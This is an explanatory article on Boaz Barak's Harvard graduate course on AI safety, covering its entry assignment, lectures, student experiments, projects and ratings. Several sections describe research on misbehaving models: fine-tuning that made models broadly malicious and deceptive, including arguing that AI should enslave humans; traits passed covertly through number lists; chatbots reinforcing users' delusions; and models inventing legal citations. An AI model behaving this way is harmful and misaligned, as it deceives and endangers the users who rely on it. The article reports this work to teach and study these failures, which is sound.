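# Boaz Barak's Harvard Course on AI Safety and Alignment (CS 2881R)

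## What the course is, who teaches it and how students were admitted

CS 2881R is a graduate course at Harvard University on the safety and alignment of artificial intelligence (AI). Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. Boaz Barak first taught the course in fall 2025 and is teaching it again in fall 2026. He is a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

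In its first year the class met on Thursdays from 3:45 to 6:30 pm. Students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could also take it through cross-registration. The course page, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), lists these prerequisites: comfort with proofs, probability and information theory, the content of an undergraduate machine learning course, and enough Python to train a basic neural network. Attendance was mandatory. Barak encouraged students to use generative AI as much as they could for studying, assignments and projects, and warned them that he would expect more ambitious work as a result.

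The course was Harvard's first on AI safety, according to Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, whose *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* describes how the staff ran it. Other universities had started earlier. When Barak asked for advice in a public July 2025 post, *Call for suggestions*, people pointed him to existing courses at Princeton, Toronto and Stanford.

### Barak and the origins of the course

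Barak is known for his work in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do with limited time and memory. He says he earned his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute, held a tenured post at Princeton and worked as a principal researcher at Microsoft Research New England before joining Harvard. Since fall 2025 he has split his time between Harvard and OpenAI. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, which he wrote a few weeks into the first semester, he described himself as a part-time Catalyst Professor at Harvard and a part-time member of OpenAI's alignment team. He told students that holding both roles was a potential conflict of interest.

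The course grew out of a seminar that had little to do with safety. Its official title is still "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety" (ML stands for machine learning), and Barak categorizes it on his blog under *ML Theory seminar*, with older posts in which he and his students worked through a technique from statistical physics. The focus on safety came from his course on the foundations of deep learning, where he gave a three-hour lecture on the subject in April 2023.

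In *Thoughts on AI safety*, the post he wrote after that lecture, Barak listed harms ranging from self-driving car crashes and unfair bail decisions to job losses, hacking and, at the extreme, AI systems that act as adversaries and take control of the future away from humanity. He suggested sorting these risks by whether more capable AI would reduce or increase them. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, his July 2025 announcement of CS 2881R to students, he named scale and measurement as the course's two themes. For scale, he proposed asking a similar question, whether each safety problem and each proposed remedy gets better or worse as AI systems grow. On measurement, he argued that AI researchers have repeatedly managed to improve whatever they could measure, but that safety is hard to measure because it can depend on worst cases, on interactions among several people and machines, or on behaviour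 such as cheating that is difficult even to define.

Barak was still deciding what to cover when he called for suggestions two months before the first class. He wanted to include malfunction, misuse, surveillance, arms races and loss of control, along with company policy, regulation and forecasting methods. He hoped to draw lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. He also wanted 80% of the course to be technical, with research papers and hands-on projects, because he gets "antsy" without some mathematics and code. He admitted that these wishes conflicted somewhat. He ruled out adapting another university's syllabus wholesale because he had never managed to teach from someone else's material.

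In the replies, a commenter from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, wanted a sizeable share of the course to cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goal while appearing to do what it was asked. Another reader recommended the theory of how an agent can trust or check another that reasons better. Barak answered that this was close to his background in computational complexity, where researchers study how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover, but that he planned to keep the course "very empirical". He also made the entry task empirical, requiring applicants to run an experiment.

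### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

The experiment concerned one way alignment can fail. Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang, three students who wrote up the first lecture, list the main approaches to specifying what an AI system should do: abstract principles (such as Asimov's laws of robotics), training in good character traits, and a model spec, which is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. All of them depend on a model applying what it learned in training to cases that training did not contain.

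Much of that training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the desired answer more likely. One would expect a few thousand examples about one subject to change how the model handles that subject and little else.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. None of the training examples concerned politics, ethics or personal advice. Yet on questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. Emergent misalignment is this kind of broad bad behaviour, which appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of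 bad examples.

Researchers only partly understand why emergent misalignment happens. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the result, suggested in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that the fine-tuning rewards malicious behaviour in one domain while nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. That would explain why the damage can spread, but not why it actually does. A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, partly explains this. Its experiments show that a model can learn the narrow bad habit alone, but that the general version is measurably more stable and more efficient, so training tends to produce it. The paper also reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

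Barak based the homework on a follow-up by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault so that they can study it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. Turner and Soligo's team built three new datasets of harmful examples and used them to produce small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, up from 6% and 69% in earlier work. Coherence matters because fine-tuning can break a model, and a garbled answer is poor evidence of bad values.

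Turner, Soligo and colleagues got the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, or weights, and across three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). They also got it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry in a model's weight matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* with *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows, where *r* is the rank of the adapter. The model then computes with *W* + *sBA*, where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 4.2 million numbers, LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 65,536, and LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 4,096. They found that a single rank-1 adapter could be enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

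### Homework Zero

Students can afford work on this scale, and Barak used it as the application to the course. He capped the class, partly to keep discussion workable and partly because computing power was limited. Applicants had to submit "Homework Zero" by August 4, 2025, a month before the first lecture. Students who had filled in an interest form were invited to a code repository with starter code and submission instructions. Barak offered to refund up to $40 of computing costs and said that doing the homework did not guarantee a place. By September he had also put the assignment on the public course website, as he noted in *CS 2881* (2025), so people outside the two universities could try it.

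The task was to repeat a variant of the emergent misalignment experiment, following Turner, Soligo and colleagues, and see whether the result held. The experimenter fine-tunes a small, well-behaved chat model on bad answers in a single field, then asks it questions from other fields. A second model scores each answer separately for alignment and coherence. The original model has to answer the same questions, because otherwise the experimenter can't tell how much of the bad behaviour came from the fine-tuning.

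One public worked example is a model card (the description that accompanies a shared model) titled *Emergent Misalignment Model (Harvard CS 2881 HW0)*. Its author fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, using LoRA at rank 16 and seven passes through the data. These settings may be the author's own choices, and it is unclear from the card whether the author applied for the course. The resulting model dismissed the need for a doctor, as one would expect, but it also told users that diversifying their investments was optional and that they could choose a career without advice from others.

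The author also looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates misaligned from normal behaviour. The original model scored −1.58 on this measure and the fine-tuned one scored +6.75. Subtracting the direction while the model was running restored some of its alignment.

The card's evidence doesn't fully support its headline claim that the model gives bad advice on everything. The card quotes three answers, one of them about medicine itself, and doesn't give the rate of misbehavior needed for a comparison with the published 40%. All three answers also discourage the user from consulting anybody. That fits broad misalignment, but it fits just as well with the model having learned something much narrower, to discourage people from seeking advice. Separating the two explanations would take questions where bad advice has nothing to do with consulting experts.

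### Who got in

Rinberg reports that 274 people filled in the interest form. He puts the class at about 70 students, or 69 when reporting the response to a survey, but the figure is 65 in Harvard's official course evaluation (2025). Students who dropped the course or came from MIT might account for the difference, but this is a guess. By any of these counts, there was about one student for every four forms. This is not quite an admission rate, because the form came before the homework and some of the 274 may never have submitted it.

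Rinberg says the staff chose students by combining their homework scores with their interest and background, but doesn't say how much each counted. About half of those admitted to the graduate seminar were experienced undergraduates. The rest were graduate students, and Rinberg guesses that a fifth of these were doing PhDs. Barak noticed a wide range of backgrounds among the students, who included scientists, engineers and law students.

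Homework Zero had merit as a filter because it tested the work students would have to do in the course. When Harvard's evaluation asked what preparation the course required, students mostly named Python, experience with machine learning and the ability to read papers, and one specified being able to fine-tune models and run experiments on them. They disagreed about mathematics. One thought strong mathematical ability was necessary to understand the readings, while another wrote that the course "doesn't use any real math". The homework did not test proofs or information theory, which are near the top of the official prerequisites, but judging by the students' answers, this omission probably mattered little.

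The application also tested whether students were willing to spend part of the summer on a task that might not get them admitted. Rinberg thinks the course worked because students wanted to learn and gave the staff the benefit of the doubt when instructions were vague. A demanding application is one way to find such students, though it will also turn away some who are just as keen but have a full-time summer job. Since everyone in the class had completed the same application, there is no way to tell how much of their goodwill was due to selection.

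The task was not a very good test of whether an applicant could do research unaided. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had released their code, datasets and fine-tuned models, so a competent programmer could do much of the task by running existing code, and an AI coding tool could do much of that work. Rinberg likes replication assignments because they are hard to do but easy to check by comparing the student's figure with the published one, but concedes that AI tools may make them too easy in future. This is a bigger concern for an entry task, because the staff have little besides the submission by which to judge applicants.

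A matching figure is weak evidence of judgement, since the applicant knew beforehand what the result should be. The written part of a submission is probably more informative. In the case of the public model card, for example, the fine-tuned model shows only that its author can use the tools. The author's search for a direction inside the model shows initiative, and generalising from three quotations to "everything" shows where the author still needs teaching.

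## What happens in a weekly class: readings, lectures and experiments

Each week in CS 2881R starts with papers that students read on Perusall, a website where they can comment on a text and reply to one another. Barak goes through the comments before class to see what confused people. He noted in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that not everyone wrote much, and the staff enforced the reading only lightly. One student complained in Harvard's evaluation that some weeks had more than 150 pages of reading, which led people to start skimming early, and asked for excerpts.

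According to Chooi, Siwek and Wang's notes, the three readings for the first meeting disagree about how fast AI will change the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity. They expect hospitals, armies and other safety-critical users to adopt new AI slowly even if inventions come quickly, which gives regulators time to respond. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which, within about five years, AI systems speed up AI research until they far exceed human ability. In the third reading, the research group METR rates each model by how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, managed tasks of about 50 minutes, and that length had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would reach about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, by the start of 2030.

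Students objected that time is a poor measure of difficulty, since a tedious task can take hours but need little skill. They also asked whether slow adoption makes the *AI 2027* timeline unrealistic. Wang answered that the scenario requires only competition between developers and the use of AI inside their own laboratories, neither of which depends on public adoption. This is probably the main difference between the readings. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how AI spreads through society, so it is weaker if the important changes happen inside a few companies.

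### Lectures and the 2025 schedule

Barak gave most of the lectures. In the first, he distinguished two kinds of definition of artificial general intelligence. A definition based on capability might require that AI can do 90% of remote jobs, while one based on impact might require that it has replaced half of them. AI could meet the first definition years before the second. Chooi and colleagues give the example of the electric car, which went into mass production in 1996 but took another 20 years to attract a significant number of drivers.

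The sixth lecture, on recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems), was more mathematical. The class let *I* stand for the intelligence of AI systems, measured by something like METR's task length, and *C* for the available computing power. It assumed that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*ᵅ*C*¹⁻ᵅ, where α is between 0 and 1, and that computing power grows at a rate proportional to *I*ᶜ. Whether this produces an "intelligence explosion" depends on *c*, which measures how strongly smarter AI speeds up the growth of computing power. If *c* is below 1, growth continues but stays slower than exponential. If *c* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *c* is above 1, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date, which in practice means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. The equations don't determine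 which case is the real one.

In the week on model specs, students wrote their own specs in groups, and the exercise ran so long that Barak had to postpone that week's experiment and skip some material. He thought the discussion was fascinating and might influence his thinking about OpenAI's spec. Guests who could not travel spoke over Zoom, which worked better than Barak had feared because the students sat together in one room and he could carry a microphone to them.

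The syllabus lists thirteen planned lectures. Its readings include the report on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step; *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill; and Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming. The table shows one reading for each week where possible, and the week's main content otherwise.

| Date (2025) | Topic | Guests | Reading or main content |
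| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sept 4 | Introduction | – | Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as a normal technology |
| Sept 11 | Modern training of language models | – | DeepSeek-R1 report |
| Sept 18 | Security | Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr (Anthropic) | Attacks on models and defences |
| Sept 25 | Model specs | – | Group exercise in writing a spec |
| Oct 2 | Content policies | Ziad Reslan (OpenAI) | Moderation and enforcement |
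| Oct 9 | Recursive self-improvement | – | *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* |
| Oct 16 | Capabilities and safety | – | Responsible scaling, catastrophic risks |
| Oct 23 | Scheming, reward hacking, deception | Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research) | Carlsmith's report on scheming |
| Oct 30 | Economic impacts | Ronnie Chatterji (OpenAI) | Jobs, productivity and inequality |
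| Nov 6 | Interpretability | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Jack Lindsey (Anthropic), Bowen Baker and Leo Gao (OpenAI) | Reading a model's internal activity |
| Nov 13 | Emotional reliance and persuasion | – | Regulation, standards and audits |
| Nov 20 | Military and surveillance uses | – | Autonomous weapons, escalation |
| Dec 4 | Possible futures of AI | – | Student project presentations |

In the week on security, Carlini and Warr of Anthropic discussed how people attack AI systems and how developers can protect them.

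### The student experiments

In nearly every class, a group of about four volunteers gave a roughly 15-minute presentation on an experiment related to the lecture. They got no grade for it. Barak had worried that the groups would not have time to do anything worthwhile, but the results pleasantly surprised him. He also wanted students to present failed experiments, because researchers usually hear only about finished work and can learn as much from failures.

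In week 1, Valerio Pepe presented a follow-up to Homework Zero that reversed its question, testing whether good examples in one field would improve a model's behaviour in others. The model was trained on bioethics and tested on environmental policy.

Pepe started with 50 bioethics questions, made 12 variations of each and then 10 variations of each of those, for a total of 6,000. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model, was instructed to apply four standard principles of bioethics when answering them. Pepe then fine-tuned the model on these answers without the instructions, so that it would learn to give such answers unprompted. Another copy of the model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to environmental policy questions for alignment and coherence.

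Pepe also ran two comparisons with ordinary training data, using 6,000 prompts from Tülu 3, a public collection. In one, the model trained on its own answers. In the other, it trained on the collection's answers, which came mostly from larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In both, Pepe used the test questions from the original emergent misalignment paper and had GPT-4o score the responses.

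| Training data | Alignment, before and after | Coherence, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own answers on bioethics | 77.6 → 82.4 | 81.8 → 84.9 |
| Own answers to ordinary prompts | 76.6 → 87.9 | 86.7 → 92.3 |
| Others' answers to ordinary prompts | 76.6 → 79.9 | 86.7 → 75.4 |

Every change except the small alignment gain in the last row was larger than the 95% confidence intervals would explain. Bioethics training improved the model's answers on environmental policy, but the improvement may have had little to do with ethics. The model had written the bioethics answers itself, and training on its own answers to ordinary prompts raised the scores by more. The two runs used different questions and judges, so their scores are not directly comparable. Settling the question would require training the model on its own answers about an unrelated subject, such as cooking, and then testing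 it on environmental policy. A model with a billion parameters is also a weak judge of its own answers.

The gain from ordinary prompts is odd, because a model trained on random samples of its own output should on average stay about the same. The samples don't pull its weights in any particular direction. Pepe suggested that the training reinforces habits that were already good. Or the model may have learned to favour the 6,000 answers it happened to give and so become less random, which would make a small model more coherent. Lowering the randomness setting on the original model would be an easy way to test this second explanation.

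Pepe argued that coherence fell in the last row because training on anyone else's answers confuses the model, which should harm alignment too. The alignment score did not fall, so the data support only the part about coherence.

The week 2 lecture covered reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The experiment applied the same method to the much simpler problem of choosing a name for the sentence "You are X", placed before a question. The plan was to start with the names of 10,000 notable people and find which one gave the model the best benchmark results.

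Each name *i* has an adjustable number *P*[*i*]. The chance of drawing that name is exp(*P*[*i*]) divided by the sum of exp(*P*) over all the names, so the chances always add up to one and a higher number means a better chance. The program draws a name, runs the model on some questions with that prefix and records the score *R*. In the standard version of the method, it then changes the number for every name *j* by

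*η* × (*R* − *b*) × (*d* − *p*),

where *η* is a step size, *b* is the average score so far, *p* is the current chance of drawing name *j*, and *d* is 1 for the name just drawn and 0 for all others. An above-average score raises the drawn name and lowers the rest, and a below-average score does the opposite.

Suppose there are only three names, all starting at 0, with a step size of 5 and an average score held at 60% to keep the arithmetic short. The program draws Einstein and the model scores 80%, which is 0.2 above average. Multiplying that by the step size gives 5 × 0.2 = 1, so Einstein's number rises by 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and the other two each fall by 0.33. Next the program draws Presley and the model scores 50%.

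| Name | Chance at start | After Einstein scores 80% | After Presley scores 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albert Einstein | 33.3% | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Marie Curie | 33.3% | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Elvis Presley | 33.3% | 21.2% | 12.5% |

Curie's chance fell by more than a third, although the program never tried that name. With three names, the imbalance corrects itself quickly. With 10,000, a name that happens to be tried on a few easy questions can pull ahead before the program has tried most of the others, so the experimenter needs small steps, many runs and new questions to test the winner. Harvard students posted a write-up, *Optimizing Prompts with Reinforcement Learning*, on October 1, 2025.

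Comparisons in these short experiments were not always fair. In week 6, a group tested whether several AI agents working together do better than one. In classifying medical data, agents arranged as a branching tree reached an accuracy of 0.916, agents around a central coordinator 0.890, and a single agent 0.854. But the teams made seven calls to the model and the single agent made one, so the difference could come from either the extra computation or the teamwork.

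Rinberg thought the presentations were a very good idea but that students needed clearer guidance and should get credit for them, perhaps in place of the midterm project.

### What changed in fall 2026

The 2026 course moved several topics earlier in the term and brought in different speakers. Carlini returned on September 10 to discuss what AI systems can do in hacking and cyber defence. The following week, Barak taught model training and added inference, which means running a trained model. On September 24, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, spoke about recursive self-improvement and where AI is heading. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones spoke on October 1. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke on October 8 about grading, reward hacking and alignment.

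Kokotajlo had already taken part remotely, answering a student's question in the notes on the first lecture in 2025. The student asked why *AI 2027* does not put export controls on chips at the top of its list of remedies. Kokotajlo thought the controls were probably good, but that the United States would waste even a two-year lead over China by letting China steal the models and by racing ahead instead of using the time to be careful.

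In 2025, Barak spoke to the class about self-improvement and OpenAI's chief economist spoke about economics. In 2026, people from outside OpenAI covered both topics. Economics also moved from the ninth week to the fifth, and reward hacking from the eighth to the sixth, which leaves students more time to use the material in their projects.

### Following the course from outside

Most of the course material is open to anyone. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) links to a YouTube playlist of the lectures, the lecture notes and the student projects. A fixed camera recorded the lectures, so the videos can miss the whiteboard and parts of the discussion. Guests could also ask the staff not to record them. Students also published about a dozen posts on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The posts cover the first eight weeks fairly well, but the videos are the main resource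 on interpretability, persuasion and military uses. Groups of students are writing notes on the 2026 lectures for Barak's blog, some with slides and experiment code.

A self-learner could start with *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* and try Homework Zero at the end. Anyone who can't yet program can skip the homework and begin with the notes and video for week 1, which need no technical background. Week 2 should come next, because reward hacking and much of the work on scheming are hard to understand without knowing how reinforcement learning works. After that the order matters less. Where both years cover a topic, the 2026 lecture is usually better, particularly on hacking, where models have changed most. The 2025 readings are still useful for their arguments, but their figures on model capabilities are out of date.

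The materials can't provide other people to argue with. Harvard's evaluation gives some idea of how much debate the students themselves had.

### OpenAI, the guests and classroom debate

The most obvious objection to the course is that Barak works at OpenAI. Harvard's syllabus has a notice about this conflict of interest in capital letters. The notice says that the class will discuss models from several companies, that students are encouraged to use them, and that anyone troubled by the conflict can contact Barak, the other staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. Barak adds that he would consider it a great success if graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

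Barak acknowledged a possible bias toward OpenAI, though disclosing a bias to students doesn't remove it. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he wrote that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its methods better, such as its model spec and deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. He was not yet sure how well he was handling the conflict of interest. When a commenter was surprised that outside speakers were hard to find and suggested cold emails, Barak named seven who had already agreed. He said he wanted lectures that built on what the class had already seen rather than a series of visitors giving their usual talks.

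Of the ten guests on the syllabus, four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one each at Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Barak's list adds Joel Becker of METR. Eight of these eleven guests came from three companies that build the most advanced models. The list may not be complete, since one student praised "the economists' presentations" and the syllabus names only one economist. Still, OpenAI's competitors were well represented, but few guests had no stake in the industry, and inviting more speakers from Anthropic would not change that.

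One student made this criticism forcefully in Harvard's evaluation, writing that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student called much of that work speculative and wanted the whole class to argue about it and question the guests. But the room had group tables, which made it hard to see everyone else, and almost every session went on YouTube, which the student thought would keep discussion from becoming too controversial. The same passage appears under two questions, so it should count as one complaint. In a separate staff survey with 21 responses, students also asked for more time to challenge speakers, and a few thought that recording made people less candid.

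On the official questions about open discussion, 29 of 31 students agreed that their classmates listened with an open mind, and 27 of 29 felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. Barak scored 4.59 out of 5 for encouraging participation, slightly above the department's average of 4.49. Fewer than half the class answered the first two questions, but the results suggest that recording silenced few people. They are much weaker evidence on the "gospel" complaint, because a student can feel comfortable speaking in a class that seldom discusses whether the companies' approach is right.

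One student disliked the course's closeness to industry. The first week's reading counts against that complaint, since Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of what AI companies and their safety researchers predict. Other students valued the closeness, and one told future students that the course gives a sense of the conversations going on inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

After the semester ended, a commenter on LessWrong raised the issue again, pointing out that OpenAI had written on its alignment blog about developing AI capable of recursive self-improvement. The commenter compared the danger to that of building mirror life, organisms made from mirror-image molecules that natural immune systems might be unable to fight, and worried that courses like this one would dismiss such concerns and focus on short-term harms that could embarrass the companies. Another commenter replied that ties to OpenAI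 were acceptable if the instructor made clear that many reasonable people consider the leading companies highly irresponsible, and trusted that Barak had done so. This person was more worried that people with the strongest fears about AI rarely get to teach such courses.

The course gave recursive self-improvement its own week in both years. The 2025 session mostly covered how fast it might happen and what might slow it down, rather than whether a company should attempt it. That question is awkward for an instructor whose employer is doing so. Someone running a similar course could have a guest who opposes the work address it, and turn the camera off for the discussion afterwards.

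## Research assignments, student projects and course ratings

Students in CS 2881R did two graded research projects. For the midterm, which the staff called the mini-project, students repeated an experiment from one of five AI safety papers with a small change of their own, such as rewording the prompts or trying another model or dataset. The course reimbursed each group about $50 for computing.

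For the final project, students made a poster and wrote a 5–10 page paper in the format of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most worked in groups of two to four. According to Rinberg's *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, groups could extend a replication, much as in the midterm, or start on an open research question. The staff judged open-ended projects more on their tests, their review of earlier work and their "theory of change", an account of how the research would make AI safer.

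Work on the final project started in early November. About two weeks later, each group had to meet a teaching fellow and write a one-page proposal. The rest of the class could read the proposals but mostly didn't, and Rinberg thinks the proposals helped mainly by making students write something down. Papers were due on December 3 and posters on December 10. The course reimbursed up to about $500 per project, though most groups spent much less.

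### Why the staff chose replications

As in Homework Zero, the staff chose replications because they are hard to do but easy to check. Replications also suited Rinberg's view that many AI safety papers have the flavour of "we tried a thing and it worked", and that academics are well placed to find out when such results don't hold.

The staff required students to change the experiment partly because AI coding tools make replications easier. Rinberg thought this requirement was enough in 2025 to make students do more than point Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at existing code. But a new variation has no published answer to check against, so the part of the task that is hardest to do with AI tools is also the hardest to grade. Some variations are easy for the tools too, since swapping in another model may take only a few lines of code. A short oral exam, in which students explain why they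 trust their result, would probably be a better safeguard than a more elaborate replication.

### Replications that went further

Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) lists 19 projects, while Rinberg counts about 23. He had written a long list of suggested projects, and about five groups chose from it. Others preferred what he calls "flashy" topics from class. Some projects studied attacks on models.

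Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, tested whether a model can notice interference with its own internal activity. Anthropic had reported that its Claude models sometimes can. The students used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. To find a direction representing a concept, they recorded the model's activity on a word such as "satellites" and subtracted its average activity on a large set of other words. They added this direction, at a chosen strength, to one of the model's 32 layers while it answered a question. In the main test, they told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

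| Task | Chance | Average over all settings | Best setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the injection and name the concept | 0% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Say whether there was an injection | 50% | 19.6% | 60% |
| Pick the concept from ten options | 10% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Classify the strength into four levels | 25% | 18.3% | 70% |

The 20% matches Anthropic's figure exactly, but this is partly luck because it comes from the best combination of layer, strength and type of direction. The averages are low partly because incoherent answers counted as failures. When the students injected two concepts at once, the model never named both.

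They concluded that the model could reliably judge the strength of an injection, but the 70% result doesn't support this. At the best setting, every injection had a strength of 9, so the right answer was always "moderate", and a model inclined to give that answer would score well without detecting anything.

Hahami and colleagues later revised the paper as *Detecting the Disturbance* and added better controls. They asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found that a general bias toward "yes" could explain the model's apparent success at detecting injections. They then asked the model which of ten sentences contained the injection, or which of two injections was stronger, because a bias toward "yes" doesn't help with either task. The model did far better than chance, but only for injections in the early layers, where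 later layers can still turn the signal into an answer. In the course version, the model had judged strength best for injections in the later layers. The tasks differ, but the reversal is another reason to doubt the 70% figure.

In *AI-induced psychosis*, Chung, Liu and colleagues repeated Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis*, a non-clinical investigation of chatbots that reinforce users' delusions. xAI's Grok-3 played nine people with delusions in 12-turn conversations with four other models, and GPT-4o scored how far each reply confirmed the delusion. Kimi-K2-Thinking confirmed delusions least, and GPT-5 confirmed them less than GPT-4o, but all four did so to some extent.

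The group then tried three remedies on GPT-4o. Periodic reality checks reduced the average score by 47%, from 1.95 to 1.04. Instructions to behave like a therapist reduced it by 29%. Combining the two and adding summaries of the user's beliefs reduced it by 39%, though the difference from reality checks alone could be due to chance.

The poster gives the score range as 1 to 5, which must be a mistake. On that scale, an average of 1.04 would require nearly every score to be 1, yet the poster reports a standard deviation of 1.13. The scale probably started at 0, in which case the 47% is correct. A larger problem is that the experiment involved no real users and GPT-4o graded its own replies. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since built an evaluation from real transcripts, which would be a good test of the reality checks.

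In *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues studied how one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. For instance, if a model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, a second model fine-tuned on those lists may come to like owls. A prompt can have a similar effect, because a model links certain numbers with certain animals. When the students told a model to love one of these numbers, the probability that it named the linked animal as its favourite rose from 1% to 93%. The probability was 75% with Roman numerals, 71% with Chinese and 34% with Thai, so the effect depends partly on how the number is written.

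The group also looked for where fine-tuning stores the trait. Training LoRA adapters in only the first layer was enough if they were in the part that processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Adapters in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, did not work. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, supports the idea that early layers are important.

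Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it as noisy and highly dependent on context. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that it also appears with full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. The students trained only LoRA adapters, so their finding about where the effect is located may not apply to full fine-tuning.

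They had less success finding a way to screen training data. They scored number lists against a persona vector for liking dolphins, a direction in the model's activity associated with that trait. The lists that carried the trait looked no different from neutral ones on this measure.

### Projects on new questions

In *Sure, I Can Draft a Complaint! LLM Hallucination in Pro Se Litigation*, Murphy, a student at Harvard Law School, asked how often AI models invent case law for people who sue without a lawyer. Murphy used three kinds of dispute under Massachusetts law: a tenant suing a landlord, a parent seeking to change a custody order, and an injured person claiming negligence. Each kind had ten sets of facts, and each set had ten variations of names and other details. Five OpenAI models each drafted a complaint for every variation, 1,500 in all. A program looked up the cited cases in CourtListener,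 a free legal database.

GPT-5.1, the best of the five models, invented 5.6% of the cases it cited, and the worst invented over 30%. Even at the lower rate, a complaint that cites ten cases has a 44% chance of including at least one invented case, assuming the errors are independent. But the database is incomplete, so some of the "invented" cases may be real.

Murphy also had GPT-5-mini check whether the real cases supported the claims that cited them. By this measure, GPT-5.1 misused between 50% and 78% of its real citations, depending on the topic. Murphy found these results suspicious and read some of the cases. Some of the citations were indeed wrong. One complaint, for example, cited a custody case in which the court had expressly declined to consider the kind of change the complaint requested. GPT-5-mini had marked others as misused because its standard for a match was too strict. The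 rate of invented cases is therefore much more reliable than the rate of misused ones.

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a 2026 post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that free and low-cost models are probably not getting better at avoiding invented citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) adds that people without lawyers account for a growing share of the AI-invented citations that reach courts, and are the least likely to have access to the databases needed to check them.

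Another group tried to identify which model had written a piece of text. According to Harvard's project list, the group collected responses from seven major models to 4,410 ordinary prompts and converted the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. A classifier trained on these embeddings identified the right model 89% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. It also worked on versions of the models that were not included in its training data.

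Sun, Yin and colleagues had already trained a classifier for the same purpose in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, so the basic idea wasn't new. The 89% accuracy is for choosing among seven known models. Accuracy would probably be lower for an anonymous text, which could come from another model or have been edited by a person.

Of these five projects, only the one on introspection seems to be on arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review.

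### How students rated the course

Of 65 students, 44 (68%) responded to Harvard's official evaluation, but only 35 of them (54% of the class) rated the course overall. The evaluation's questions use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | CS 2881R | Department average | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course overall | 4.43 | 3.99 | 35 |
| Materials | 4.41 | 4.13 | 34 |
| Assignments | 4.19 | 3.79 | 32 |
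| Feedback on work | 3.59 | 3.68 | 32 |
| Barak overall | 4.55 | 4.40 | 29 |
| Barak's availability outside class | 4.04 | 4.27 | 24 |

The students who didn't answer may have liked the course less. For the whole class to average no more than 3.99, the other 30 students would have had to give it an average of about 3.5. That is possible, but other courses have missing responses too, so this one was probably more popular than most in the department. The ratings are weak evidence of how much other students would like it, because everyone in the class had done a summer assignment to get in. They also don't measure how much anyone learned.

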